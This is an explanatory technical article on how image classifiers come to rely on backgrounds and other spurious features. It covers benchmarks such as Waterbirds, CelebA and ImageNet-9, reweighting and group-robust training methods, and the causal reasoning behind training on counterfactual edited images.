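# Counterfactual images for reducing classifiers' reliance on backgrounds and other spurious features

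## Spurious features, groups and worst-group error

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as "waterbird" or "landbird". Its developers train a neural network on thousands of labelled photographs, adjusting its parameters until its outputs match the labels. The network can learn to use any regularity in those photographs, including ones outside the labelled object. Most photographs of ducks show them on water, so a network that responds to water will label most ducks correctly but fail on a duck standing in a wood.

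*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) lists several real cases of spurious features from earlier work. In ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, most pictures of butterflies also show flowers, and most pictures of the tench, a freshwater fish, show an angler holding it. Networks trained to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays relied on metal tokens that differed between hospitals.

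One way to reduce a classifier's reliance on spurious features is to train it on counterfactual images, which change one chosen factor of an original image, such as the background, and keep everything else the same. Making these images takes effort and can go wrong. Several easier methods try to make better use of existing photographs instead. Comparing these approaches requires measuring how often the classifiers fail on unusual images.

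### Four groups of birds

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built Waterbirds, a dataset that much of the later work uses for testing. They cut each bird out of a photograph from the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection, using a mask that marks which pixels belong to the bird, and pasted it onto a scene from the Places collection. Gulls, pelicans, mallards and other seabirds and waterfowl are labelled "waterbird", and every other species is labelled "landbird". The scenes show either oceans and lakes or bamboo and broadleaf forests. Pasting gives full control over the background but makes the images somewhat less realistic.

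The bird is the *core feature* because it determines the label. The background is a *spurious feature* because it predicts the label in the training data but does not determine it, so the correlation may not hold when the classifier is used. A *group* is all images that share one label and one value of the spurious feature. Two labels and two kinds of background make four groups. Sagawa and colleagues deliberately made these groups uneven, placing 95% of the waterbirds on water backgrounds and 95% of the landbirds on land backgrounds.

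| Group | Training images | Share of training set | Accuracy of a rule that sees only the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | 100% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 3.8% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 1.2% | 0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | 100% |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*, rare in training because they break the usual link. (Readers who check these counts elsewhere may be puzzled. Kirichenko and colleagues, and also Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, print the same four numbers with land and water exchanged throughout. The original paper gives waterbirds on land as the smallest group, with 56 images.)

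A rule that uses only the background, predicting "waterbird" for water and "landbird" for land, is right on every image in the two majority groups and wrong on every image in the two minority groups. It therefore classifies 3,498 + 1,057 = 4,555 of the 4,795 training images correctly, or 95%. On the validation and test sets it gets exactly half of the images right, because Sagawa and colleagues divided each kind of bird equally between land and water in those sets.

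*Worst-group accuracy* picks out that failure. If $\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$ is the accuracy of classifier $f$ on group $g$, then

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g}\, \mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

and *worst-group error* is 100% minus this figure. The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

Papers calculate average accuracy on Waterbirds in different ways. Sagawa and colleagues weight the four groups' test accuracies by each group's share of the training set, and many later papers do the same. Under that convention, the background rule would have an average accuracy of 95% even though it mislabels half the test images. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) instead reports the unweighted share of test images classified correctly, so averages from different papers may not be comparable. Worst-group accuracy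 does not have this problem, but it covers only the groups that someone has defined.

### Why ordinary training settles on the background

Ordinary training goes by the name of empirical risk minimisation (ERM). It looks for the parameters $\theta$ with the smallest average loss over the $n$ training images,

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

where the loss $\ell$ is a number that grows as the network's answer for image $x_i$ departs from the correct label $y_i$. Every image has the same weight. The 240 minority images in Waterbirds make up 5% of the sum, and the 56 waterbirds on land about 1%, so a network that follows the background can already have a low average loss. Sagawa and colleagues exposed the trade by penalising large parameters so heavily that the network could no longer fit every image. ERM then reached 97.6% average accuracy on the training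 set and 35.7% on the worst training group.

Backgrounds are also easy to learn because, as Roder and Schweighofer point out, they tend to have simple features and often fill most of the frame. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) gathers evidence that networks trained by gradient descent learn simple functions before complex ones. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) documents an extreme form of this on synthetic data with several predictive features, whose complexity is measured by how many straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the classes. Scrambling the simplest feature reduced the trained networks to chance accuracy, but they still performed perfectly with all the more complex features scrambled. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) rigorously defines the effect and establishes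 it for networks with a single hidden layer.

Modern networks are large enough to fit every training image, including the 240 in which the background does not match the bird. With standard settings, ERM labelled all the Waterbirds training images correctly but reached only 60.0% accuracy on the worst group at test. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) attributed the gap to memorisation. A network can label a particular waterbird in a forest correctly by using incidental details of that image, which will not recur in new ones. A network that otherwise relies on the background has to memorise only the 240 mismatched images, while one that relies on the bird has to memorise every image in which the bird is hard to identify. If there are more than 240 of those, relying on the background requires less memorisation.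 Consistent with this account, larger models in their simulations did worse on the worst group only when the majority groups were big enough and the spurious feature carried a clear enough signal relative to the core feature.

A network that relies on the background may still have learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on their own versions of Waterbirds, then tested them on birds against plain grey backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on grey backgrounds from the start. When the training set had no minority images, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which presumably helps, but networks without pretraining gave similar results on synthetic images. The exception was a dataset that paired handwritten digits with photographs of cars and trucks, in which the digit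 always matched the label and was far simpler than the vehicle.

Much larger models trained on far broader data also have trouble with these images. Roder and Schweighofer tested three general-purpose models on Waterbirds without training them on it. Worst-group accuracy was 31.5% for CLIP, which matches images to text, 38.0% for the segmentation model SAM 3, and 70.6% for Qwen3-VL, a language model that accepts images and was prompted to ignore the background. Some of the shortfall may come from the category itself, since "waterbird" here means a fixed list of species that a model has no way to infer.

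### Methods that reuse the photographs at hand

If equal weights are the trouble, the obvious fix is to change them. *Reweighting* in its simplest form divides the loss on each image by $\hat p_{g}$, the share of its group in the training set:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{\hat p_{g_i}}\,\ell(x_i, y_i; \theta).$$

One waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. *Resampling* produces the same balance by drawing from the four groups with equal probability at each training step, so the network is trained repeatedly on the same 56 images of waterbirds on land. *Subsampling* discards images until every group is as small as the smallest, which in Waterbirds leaves 4 × 56 = 224 images out of 4,795. If the memorisation account is right, this also removes the advantage of relying on the background, since doing so no longer leaves fewer exceptions than relying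 on the bird. Idrissi and colleagues also tried balancing only the labels, which requires no knowledge of backgrounds. In Waterbirds this equalises the numbers of waterbirds and landbirds but leaves 95% of each on their usual background.

The weights in these schemes stay fixed. GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimisation), the method that Sagawa and colleagues introduced Waterbirds to test, lets them move. Its objective is the loss of whichever group is currently worst:

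$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta), \qquad L_g(\theta) = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i:\,g_i=g} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta),$$

with $n_g$ the number of training images in group $g$. Jumping from one worst group to the next makes training unstable, so the algorithm keeps a weight $q_g$ for each group, with the weights adding up to 1, and shifts them gradually. Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026), in *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, write the update as

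$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g \exp(\eta L_g)}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'} \exp(\eta L_{g'})},$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. After each update of the weights, the network's parameters take a step that reduces the weighted loss $\sum_g q_g L_g$. Suppose all four weights start at 0.25, $\eta$ is 0.01, and the loss on waterbirds on land stays 2 units above the loss on the other groups. After 100 updates its weight has grown to 0.71. As the network improves on that group the loss falls, and the weight moves on to whichever group has become the worst.

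Like reweighting, GroupDRO has little effect once a network fits every training image, because the loss is then near zero in all groups. On CelebA, a dataset of faces described below, GroupDRO and ERM with standard settings both ended at 41.1% worst-group accuracy. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combine GroupDRO with a strong penalty on large parameters or with early stopping, which ends training before the network has memorised the exceptions. They also propose adding $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $C$ is a constant the user tunes and $n_g$ is the group's size. This gives more weight to small groups, where memorisation is most likely.

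Both resampling by group and GroupDRO require someone to record the background of every training image. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, avoid this with a method known by the initials JTT. They train a first network by ERM for a limited number of passes $T$ through the data and collect the images it gets wrong into an error set $E$. Then they train a second network in which those images count $\lambda$ times:

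$$\min_{\theta}\ \Big( \lambda \sum_{i \in E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) + \sum_{i \notin E} \ell(x_i, y_i; \theta) \Big).$$

For Waterbirds they chose $T = 60$ and $\lambda = 100$. The method assumes that an early network has learned the background rule and little else, so that its mistakes point to the minority groups. This was only partly true. The error set included 87.5% of the waterbirds on land (49 of 56), but they made up only about a fifth of it. About half of the set was waterbirds on water, which the first network presumably missed because waterbirds of any kind are uncommon in training. Removing the waterbirds on water from the error set cut worst-group accuracy by 6 points.

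Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues, builds on their grey-background finding. If the network already represents the bird, only the last layer, which turns its internal features into a label, needs correcting. The procedure starts with ordinary ERM training on the full, unbalanced training set. It then throws away the last layer, freezes the rest and runs a separate, group-balanced set of images through the frozen part to obtain a feature vector $z_i$ for each. A new last layer, with weights $W$ and offset $b$, comes from a logistic regression on those vectors:

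$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \sum_{i} \ell(W z_i + b,\ y_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_1 .$$

The penalty $\lVert W \rVert_1$, the sum of the absolute weights, pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The balanced set contains every validation image from the smallest group and the same number drawn at random from each of the other groups. Kirichenko and colleagues repeat the draw ten times and average the resulting weights. The refit takes minutes on one graphics processor.

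### Who needs group labels, and where

| Method | Group labels on training images | Group labels on validation images |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | Only if tuned for the worst group |
| Resampling or subsampling by group | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
| GroupDRO | Yes | Yes, for tuning |
| JTT | No | Yes, for tuning |
| DFR | No | Yes, for tuning and for refitting the last layer |

The right-hand column deserves more attention than it usually gets, because Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter more for tuning than for training itself. Tuning means choosing settings such as the learning rate, the penalty and when to stop training. When Liu and colleagues tuned JTT for average instead of worst-group accuracy, its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 86.7% to 62.5%. The validation set can be small, though, since JTT did as well with a tenth of it (119 images) as with all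 of it. Luo, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *SAGE*, argue that even a curated validation set is often unavailable in real applications. A method that generates images but picks its settings on group-labelled validation data also benefits from group labels, so a fair comparison has to let its rivals tune on the same data.

Resampling and GroupDRO can give more weight to a group of 56 images, but no amount of tuning lets them help a group that is absent from the training set. JTT cannot find mistakes in such a group either. DFR can cope with a training set that lacks a group, provided the balanced set contains it.

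### Two benchmarks without pasted backgrounds

CelebA is a collection of celebrity portraits. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender as the dataset records it. The 162,770 training images consist of 71,629 of non-blond women, 66,874 of non-blond men, 22,880 of blond women and only 1,387 of blond men. Gender alone predicts hair colour poorly. Labelling every woman blond and every man not blond gets just 55% of the training images right, while always answering "not blond" gets 85%. For blond men, both their gender and the general rarity of blond hair make a classifier more likely to answer "not blond". Researchers use the official test split unchanged because they cannot create more images of the rare group, whereas they can for Waterbirds.

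*MetaShift* (Liang and Zou, 2022) sorts photographs from the Visual Genome collection by the objects that appear together in them. The full resource holds 12,868 sets of images across 410 classes, but work on spurious features mostly uses one small task, telling cats from dogs. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses a version in which the training cats appear with sofas (231 images) or beds (380) and the training dogs with benches (145) or bikes (367). The test images show 201 cats and 259 dogs with shelves. Unlike in the other two datasets, no training group pairs either animal with the test context, so there is no rare group to weight up, and worst-group accuracy is the lower of the accuracies on cats and dogs with shelves. The labels are also less reliable. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that edit a network's internal representations, left MetaShift out after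 manual inspection found multiple mislabelled cat and dog images, some of which showed neither the animal nor the object named in their labels.

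## What a counterfactual image is and why training on one should help

Editing can supply images of a rare or absent group, for example by keeping the duck in a photograph but replacing the lake around it with a forest. Whether this helps depends on what the edit keeps fixed, and causal models let us state that precisely.

### Structural causal models, interventions and counterfactuals

A structural causal model is a set of equations for how data come about, one for each variable. Sauer and Geiger (2021), in *Counterfactual Generative Networks*, write each equation as

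$$S_j := f_j(\mathrm{PA}_j, U_j),$$

where $\mathrm{PA}_j$ stands for the variables that directly influence $S_j$, and the noise term $U_j$ covers everything the model leaves out. The noise terms are independent of one another. A simple model of bird photographs has three equations:

$$y := f_y(c, u_y), \qquad b := f_b(c, u_b), \qquad x := f_x(y, b, u_x).$$

Here $y$ is the kind of bird, $b$ the background and $x$ the picture. The noise $u_x$ includes the individual bird, its pose and its position in the frame. The hidden variable $c$ might be the place the photographer visited. It influences both the kind of bird and the background, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. A hidden common cause is called a confounder.

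An *intervention* replaces one equation and leaves the others unchanged. Setting $b$ to "forest" regardless of where the photographer went, written $do(b = \text{forest})$, cuts the link between bird and background. Running the equations with newly sampled noise then gives a picture of some bird in a forest, which Sauer and Geiger call an interventional image. A *counterfactual* image instead starts from an existing picture and keeps its noise, so it shows the same bird in the same pose in a forest. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure, due to Judea Pearl, which recovers the noise from the picture (abduction), applies the intervention (action) and reruns the equations (prediction). Cutting out the bird with a mask and pasting it onto a new scene is a crude version of this, with the bird's pixels taking the place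 of the recovered noise.

Sauer and Geiger found that classifiers did better when trained on counterfactual images than on interventional ones. They suggest that seeing several versions of the same image gives a steadier signal.

### How counterfactual images differ from related techniques

Developers routinely augment training photographs by cropping, flipping and distorting them. A flipped photograph of a duck on a lake still shows the lake, so the link between duck and background remains. Reddy and colleagues tested such methods on handwritten digits whose ink and background colours both followed the digit in 95% of training images but varied freely at test. Ordinary training reached 43.3% accuracy, and AugMix, a popular combination of distortions, reached 44.9%. Augmentation can work when it happens to alter the spurious feature. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*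 (Ilse, Tomczak and Forré, 2020) used digits whose colour predicted the label in training but mostly pointed to the wrong label at test. Random shifts of hue and position raised test accuracy from 17.1% to 74.1%, close to the 75% that the deliberately noisy labels allowed.

Adding images from an ordinary image generator also helps little, because the generator reproduces the correlations in its training data. On another set of coloured digits, Sauer and Geiger measured 35.9% test accuracy with the original images alone, 40.7% after adding images from a standard generator, and 95.1% after adding counterfactual images. Domain randomisation, a technique from robotics, breaks the correlations by randomly varying every irrelevant attribute of a simulated scene. But Sauer and Geiger point out that it requires a simulator with a control for each attribute, and photographs have no such controls.

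Two other kinds of altered image are made to change a classifier's answer. An adversarial example does this with a tiny, often barely visible perturbation that can look like random noise, while a counterfactual explanation uses a visible change that a person can interpret. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) gives two counterfactual explanations for a classifier that detects smiles. In one, the altered image shows a smiling mouth. In the other, the mouth stays the same and a watermark becomes more opaque, which suggests that the classifier relies on the watermark.

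Explanations like the watermark one can be used as training images. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a person or a program checks whether each altered image still has its original core feature. Images that do are added to the training set with their original labels, and the rest are discarded. One advantage is that nobody needs to name the spurious feature beforehand.

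*Implicit Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Robust Learning* (Zhou, Wu and Ng, 2023) shifts a photograph's internal feature vector instead of making a new picture. The shift is towards the average features of other classes, and is stronger for classes that the photograph already resembles. A formula approximates the effect of infinitely many such shifts, so training needs no image generator. However, people cannot look at a shifted vector to check that the bird is still intact.

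### Changing the background or changing the object

There are two ways to make a picture of a waterbird on land. One starts with a waterbird on water, changes the background and keeps the label. The other starts with a landbird on land, turns it into a waterbird and changes the label to match. The Waterbirds training set has 1,057 images of waterbirds on water and 3,498 of landbirds on land.

Changing the background teaches the classifier to ignore it, and changing the bird teaches the classifier which features to respond to. The survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) likewise separates tests of invariance from tests of sensitivity. Changing the bird is riskier because the label is right only if the generator draws a convincing bird of the new kind, a problem avoided by keeping the original bird's pixels.

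Reddy and colleagues used the riskier approach on CelebA, turning pictures of non-blond men into pictures of blond men and labelling them blond. With 10,000 such images added, accuracy on real blond men rose from 70.6% to 79.6%. Their training also included an extra loss term that makes the network's outputs for images of the same class more similar, so the images may not account for the whole gain.

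### The argument and its five premises

The case for training on counterfactual images rests on five premises:

1. The chosen factor does not determine the label. If it does, the new images teach the classifier to ignore something it needs.
2. The edit changes only that factor. If replacing the background also removes part of the bill, the classifier learns to do without the bill.
3. The assigned label is right. If an edit meant to turn a sparrow into a gull produces something in between, the new image adds a labelling error to the very group it was supposed to help.
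4. With the new images added, the label and the factor are independent. If some correlation remains, using the background still lowers the training loss.
5. The trained classifier then stops using the factor. If it memorises exceptions or picks up traces of the editing, it may go on relying on the background.

An edit that keeps the label correct can still harm a classifier, because a factor that does not determine the label may help predict it everywhere. Ilse and colleagues give the example of rotation. A rotated dog is still a dog, but dogs in pictures are usually upright, and a classifier can use that. They compared augmentations on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, always testing on a style left out of training. Carefully chosen colour changes gave 74.9% average accuracy, while applying every augmentation on their list, including rotation, gave 58.8%.

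### When an edit amounts to an intervention

An actual intervention on the background would mean carrying the duck into the forest and photographing it there. Ilse and colleagues ask when editing the finished picture gives the same result. In the notation used above, their condition is

$$\mathrm{edit}\big(f_x(y, b, u_x)\big) = f_x(y, b', u_x).$$

The edited photograph must be the same as the one the camera would have taken with the new background. This rules out edits that alter the bird and edits that change only some of the background's effects on the picture.

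Nobody can fully check this condition in practice, but an edit that doesn't fully meet it can still help. Ilse and colleagues simulated data with five features that came from the environment and five that came from the quantity to be predicted. Adding strong random noise to all five environmental features reduced the error to that of a model trained without them. Adding noise to only three still gave lower error than training on unaltered data, and under some conditions this held even when noise was also added to useful features.

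Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine what a counterfactual image should look like, because different causal models can fit the same data and imply different edits. More data of the same kind cannot resolve this, and knowing which factors influence which is still not enough. In their example, the older people in a collection of faces are mostly men. An editor asked to make a woman look older may wrongly make her look male too, or it may leave her hair dark, which may also be wrong because age turns hair grey. "Keep everything else the same" is therefore ambiguous whenever the changed factor has effects of its own. The same problem arises with backgrounds, since a real duck in a forest would also be in different light. Someone has to decide what should stay fixed, for example by using a mask around the bird. Pan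 and Bareinboim propose a method that is guaranteed to preserve the features a user names.

### How many edits it takes to break the link

Suppose there are two equally common classes and two yes-or-no features. The background agrees with the label in 95% of images. The core feature agrees in only 85%, because some birds are small or half hidden, and the two features' errors are independent. When the features conflict, the background is more likely to be right. The best classifier for these data therefore always predicts the label that the background indicates, and is right on 95% of images.

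Adding one copy of each image with a randomly chosen background lowers the background's overall agreement with the label to (95% + 50%)/2 = 72.5%, because half the copies agree by chance. The core feature is now more reliable, so the best classifier follows it whenever the two conflict. Using the background as well still lowers the classifier's average loss from 0.61 to 0.53 bits, because it can be 94% confident when the features agree and 68% confident when they conflict. The best classifier also still follows the background for any distant birds whose core feature is right less than 72.5% of the time. Adding more random copies weakens the link only slowly. With $k$ copies per image, the agreement is 50% + 45%/($k$ + 1), so nine copies still leave 54.5%.

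Adding one copy of each image with the opposite background is enough to make the background uninformative about the label. The background then agrees with the label in 95% of the originals and 5% of the copies, or 50% overall.

| Training set | Background agrees with label | Best classifier's decision | Accuracy on usual backgrounds | Accuracy on unusual backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 95% | Follows the background | 100% | 0% |
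| Plus one random-background copy each | 72.5% | Follows the core feature, but with confidence that depends on the background | 85% | 85% |
| Plus one opposite-background copy each | 50% | Follows the core feature alone | 85% | 85% |

Worst-group accuracy rises from 0% to 85%, but average accuracy on images like the originals falls from 95% to 85%. The calculation assumes that the classifier cannot tell copies from originals. If editing leaves a visible trace, the classifier can predict the class that usually goes with the background for originals and the other class for opposite-background copies. This rule is right on 95% of the enlarged training set but still depends entirely on the background.

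Reddy and colleagues offer a general measure of the link. Two factors $Z_i$ and $Z_j$ are unconfounded if observing one tells you exactly as much about the other as setting it would, that is, if $p(z_i \mid z_j) = p(z_i \mid do(z_j))$ for all values. They measure confounding by how far these two distributions differ on average, added up over both directions. If neither factor causes the other, setting one leaves the other unchanged, and the measure becomes

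$$2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{p(z_i, z_j)}{p(z_i)\,p(z_j)}\right],$$

which is twice the mutual information, a standard measure of statistical dependence. Treating the label as one of the factors gives 1.43 bits for the original images in the example, 0.30 with random copies and zero with opposite ones. Reddy and colleagues say that confounding is proportional to correlation, which is too strong. Random copies halve the correlation, from 0.90 to 0.45, but reduce the measure by almost four-fifths. In this example, both reach zero together.

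Their method generates images of the missing combinations for each linked pair of factors. If most sevens are red, they train a network to turn the few sevens of other colours red, then use it to make other digits red. Training on these images, again with the extra loss term, raised accuracy to 92.4% on the coloured digits where AugMix reached 44.9%. The method needs labels for the factors and at least a few exceptions to learn from.

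### From balanced data to a classifier that ignores the background

*Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels* (Makar, Packer and colleagues, 2021) proves that once the label and the factor are independent, the best possible classifier uses only the core feature, and its expected loss stays the same however the link between label and factor later changes. The proof assumes that the core feature can be recovered completely from the image, which would not be true of a bird hidden behind reeds. It also concerns the best possible classifier, which training may not find. If the memorisation account from the previous section is right, opposite-background copies should also help training find it, because a network that followed the background would have to memorise half the images instead of a few exceptions.

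Reweighting is meant to create the same balance, and with unlimited data it would produce the same classifier. With limited data, Makar and colleagues note, its results vary a lot because they depend heavily on a few images. Among 1,000 images from the worked example, the 950 with the usual background would each have a weight of 0.53 and the 50 exceptions a weight of 10. By a standard formula, the weighted set is about as informative as 190 equally weighted images.

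Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, compare the two approaches mathematically. They work mainly with text, but their analysis applies to any kind of data. It extends the opposite-background copy to a factor with $K$ possible values, by averaging the loss over all versions of each of the $N$ examples:

$$\frac{1}{NK}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} \ell\big(h(\hat{x}_i(c)),\, y_i\big),$$

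where $h$ is the classifier and $\hat{x}_i(c)$ is the edited version of example $i$ with the factor set to $c$. They derive an upper limit on the classifier's error on balanced data. For reweighting, the limit rises as the label and the factor become more closely linked. For edited data it does not, but it includes a penalty for the difference between the edits and true counterfactuals. Comparing upper limits does not prove that editing wins, although simulations pointed the same way. With a strong link, editing beat reweighting even when the edits moved the spurious feature only about a fifth of the way to its new value. Feder and colleagues also warn against counting edited versions as new independent examples. Fifty-six waterbirds on new backgrounds are still only 56 birds.

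### When ignoring the background helps

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, give the goal a formal definition. Let $X(z)$ be the image as it would have been with the factor set to $z$. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$$

for all values $z$ and $z'$, except in cases with zero probability. The duck then gets the same answer on the lake and in the forest.

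Whether invariance improves accuracy in a new setting depends on how the data arose. In a bird photograph, the label comes before the features, because the kind of bird determines how the bird looks. Veitch and colleagues prove that, for such data, the invariant classifier with the lowest expected loss in the training setting is also the best invariant classifier in a new one. This holds if only the non-causal link between label and factor changes and each label stays as common as in training. When the features come before the label, as when readers judge a review after reading it, the guarantee needs further assumptions.

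An invariant classifier beats every other classifier in the worst case only if two more conditions hold. Each background must occur with more than one label, which is true of Waterbirds but not of MetaShift's training set, where sofas appear only with cats. The image must also contain no useful information that depends on both the bird and the background, because an invariant classifier has to ignore such information even if it would help everywhere. A duck's swimming posture may be an example, since it depends on both the species and the water.

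Without counterfactual images, the usual approach is to penalise statistical dependence between the classifier's output and the background. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that removing this dependence does not guarantee that the prediction for an individual image would stay the same if its background changed. Suppose a classifier answers "waterbird" for half the pictures on water and half of those on land. Its answers are independent of the background, yet it might give the opposite answer for every bird if the background changed. We can rule this out by showing the classifier the same bird on both backgrounds, but not by using statistics from ordinary photographs.

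## Measuring how much a classifier relies on the background

Researchers can test a classifier, as well as train it, by showing it the same object on different backgrounds. If its prediction changes, it is using the background. Worst-group accuracy can also reveal this, but only when someone has sorted the images by background. Swapping backgrounds also works for classifiers trained on ordinary collections such as ImageNet, where nobody has recorded the backgrounds.

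### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built ImageNet-9 to test how much classifiers rely on backgrounds. They grouped ImageNet's narrow categories into nine broad classes: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. Each class has 5,045 training images and 450 test images.

ImageNet does not come with masks, but many of its images have a bounding box, a rectangle drawn around the object. Xiao and colleagues kept images with exactly one box and used an algorithm called GrabCut to extract the object's shape. To make a background without the object, they took the largest strip outside the box and tiled it over the object. They avoided inpainting with a neural network because the network might have learned the correlations they wanted to remove. For example, it might fill the hole in a picture of a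 flower with an insect. They also checked the test images by hand and discarded bad cut-outs.

| Variant | Object | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Mixed-Same | Unchanged | From a random image of the same class |
| Mixed-Rand | Unchanged | From a random image of a random class |
| Mixed-Next | Unchanged | From a random image of the next class in a fixed order |
| Only-FG | Unchanged | Black |
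| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged |
| Only-BG-T | Covered with tiled background | Unchanged |

The *background gap* is the accuracy a classifier loses when the backgrounds stop matching the class:

$$\text{background gap} = \mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Same}) - \mathrm{Acc}(\text{Mixed-Rand}).$$

Comparing Mixed-Rand with the original photographs would overstate the classifier's reliance on the background, because cutting and pasting also lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 (a standard 50-layer network) trained on a larger set of photographs from the nine classes correctly classified 96.3% of the originals, 89.9% of Mixed-Same and 75.6% of Mixed-Rand. Accuracy therefore fell 6.4 points with the editing and a further 14.3 points with the change of background class.

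Across several architectures, the gap was 13 to 22 points for networks trained on the nine classes and 6 to 14 points for networks trained on all of ImageNet. Xiao and colleagues could not explain the difference. Training on narrower categories reduced the gap by only 2.3 points, and training on more images of the same classes hardly changed it.

Networks trained only on images without the object classified 40% to 50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Xiao and colleagues estimate that an ordinarily trained network needs the background for about 35% of images, because it classifies the original correctly but the Mixed-Rand version incorrectly. That estimate is probably too high, since the same network's accuracy fell by 12 points on Mixed-Same, where the background still fits the class.

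They then chose backgrounds adversarially. For 87.5% of objects, they found a background from another class that made the network predict the background's class. The most effective insect background made a network predict "insect" for 52% of non-insect objects, though few backgrounds were nearly as effective. The 87.5% figure describes what an opponent with a large stock of backgrounds could do, so the background gap is a better guide to the effect of an arbitrary background.

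### What a small gap can hide

The gap shrinks when accuracy on random backgrounds rises, which is the aim, but also when accuracy on matching backgrounds falls. ResNet-50 had a gap of 14.3 points when trained on the nine classes and 6.0 when trained on all of ImageNet, but its accuracy on random backgrounds was almost the same, at 75.6% and 76.3%. Nearly all the difference came from Mixed-Same, where the nine-class version scored 89.9% and the ImageNet version 82.3%. The ImageNet version does seem to use backgrounds less, since it classified 17.8% of the Only-BG-T images correctly, compared with 43.6% for the nine-class version, but this barely improved its accuracy on random backgrounds.

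The results of training the same architecture on different variants make the problem plainer:

| Training images | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap | Only-BG-T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 73.8% | 53.6% | 20.2 | 40.5% |
| Only-FG | 47.6% | 35.9% | 11.8 | 22.6% |
| Mixed-Rand | 71.3% | 71.5% | −0.2 | 14.6% |
| Mixed-Next | 48.5% | 53.3% | −4.8 | 8.2% |

Training on objects against black nearly halves the gap, but the network is much less accurate on both matching and random backgrounds. It also beats chance on images where the object is covered, apparently because the size of the covered area indicates the size of the object. Training on Mixed-Next, where each background comes from the class after the object's, makes the gap negative. The network learns this rule, so a matching background pushes its prediction toward the wrong class. Of these training sets, only Mixed-Rand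 closes the gap mainly by raising accuracy on random backgrounds.

A gap is therefore hard to interpret without the two accuracies used to calculate it. This also applies when researchers use the gap to judge training on generated images, as Sauer and Geiger did.

### Adding noise or removing the background

Another approach leaves the object in its own scene and damages one part of the picture at a time. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, had workers draw masks for about 26,000 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, a dataset they call RIVAL10. They added random noise either to the object's pixels or to all the others, at seven strengths. If $a_{fg}$ is the accuracy with noise on the object, $a_{bg}$ the accuracy with noise on the background and $\bar a$ the average of the two, their measure of relative foreground sensitivity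 is

$$\mathrm{RFS} = \frac{a_{bg} - a_{fg}}{2\min(\bar a,\ 1-\bar a)}.$$

The denominator is the largest difference possible at that average. If a network scores 80% with a noisy background and 60% with a noisy object, the average is 70%, so the difference could be at most 60 points (100% against 40%), and RFS is 20/60, or 0.33. For a network scoring 95% and 75%, the same 20-point difference gives 20/30, or 0.67. RFS runs from −1 to 1, and negative values mean that noise on the background lowers accuracy more than noise on the object. This scaling removes some of the ambiguity of the background gap, because a network that is bad at everything no longer automatically looks good.

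Most networks were more sensitive to the object than to the background, but this varied greatly by class, and for ships and birds, noise on the background often did more harm. Heat maps of the pixels that influenced the networks highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs and branches for birds. ResNets with adversarial training, which uses images perturbed to fool the network, had the lowest scores of all the networks. This surprised Moayeri and colleagues because earlier work had linked reliance on backgrounds to being easier to fool. CLIP's training method, which matches images to captions, also tended to lower the score.

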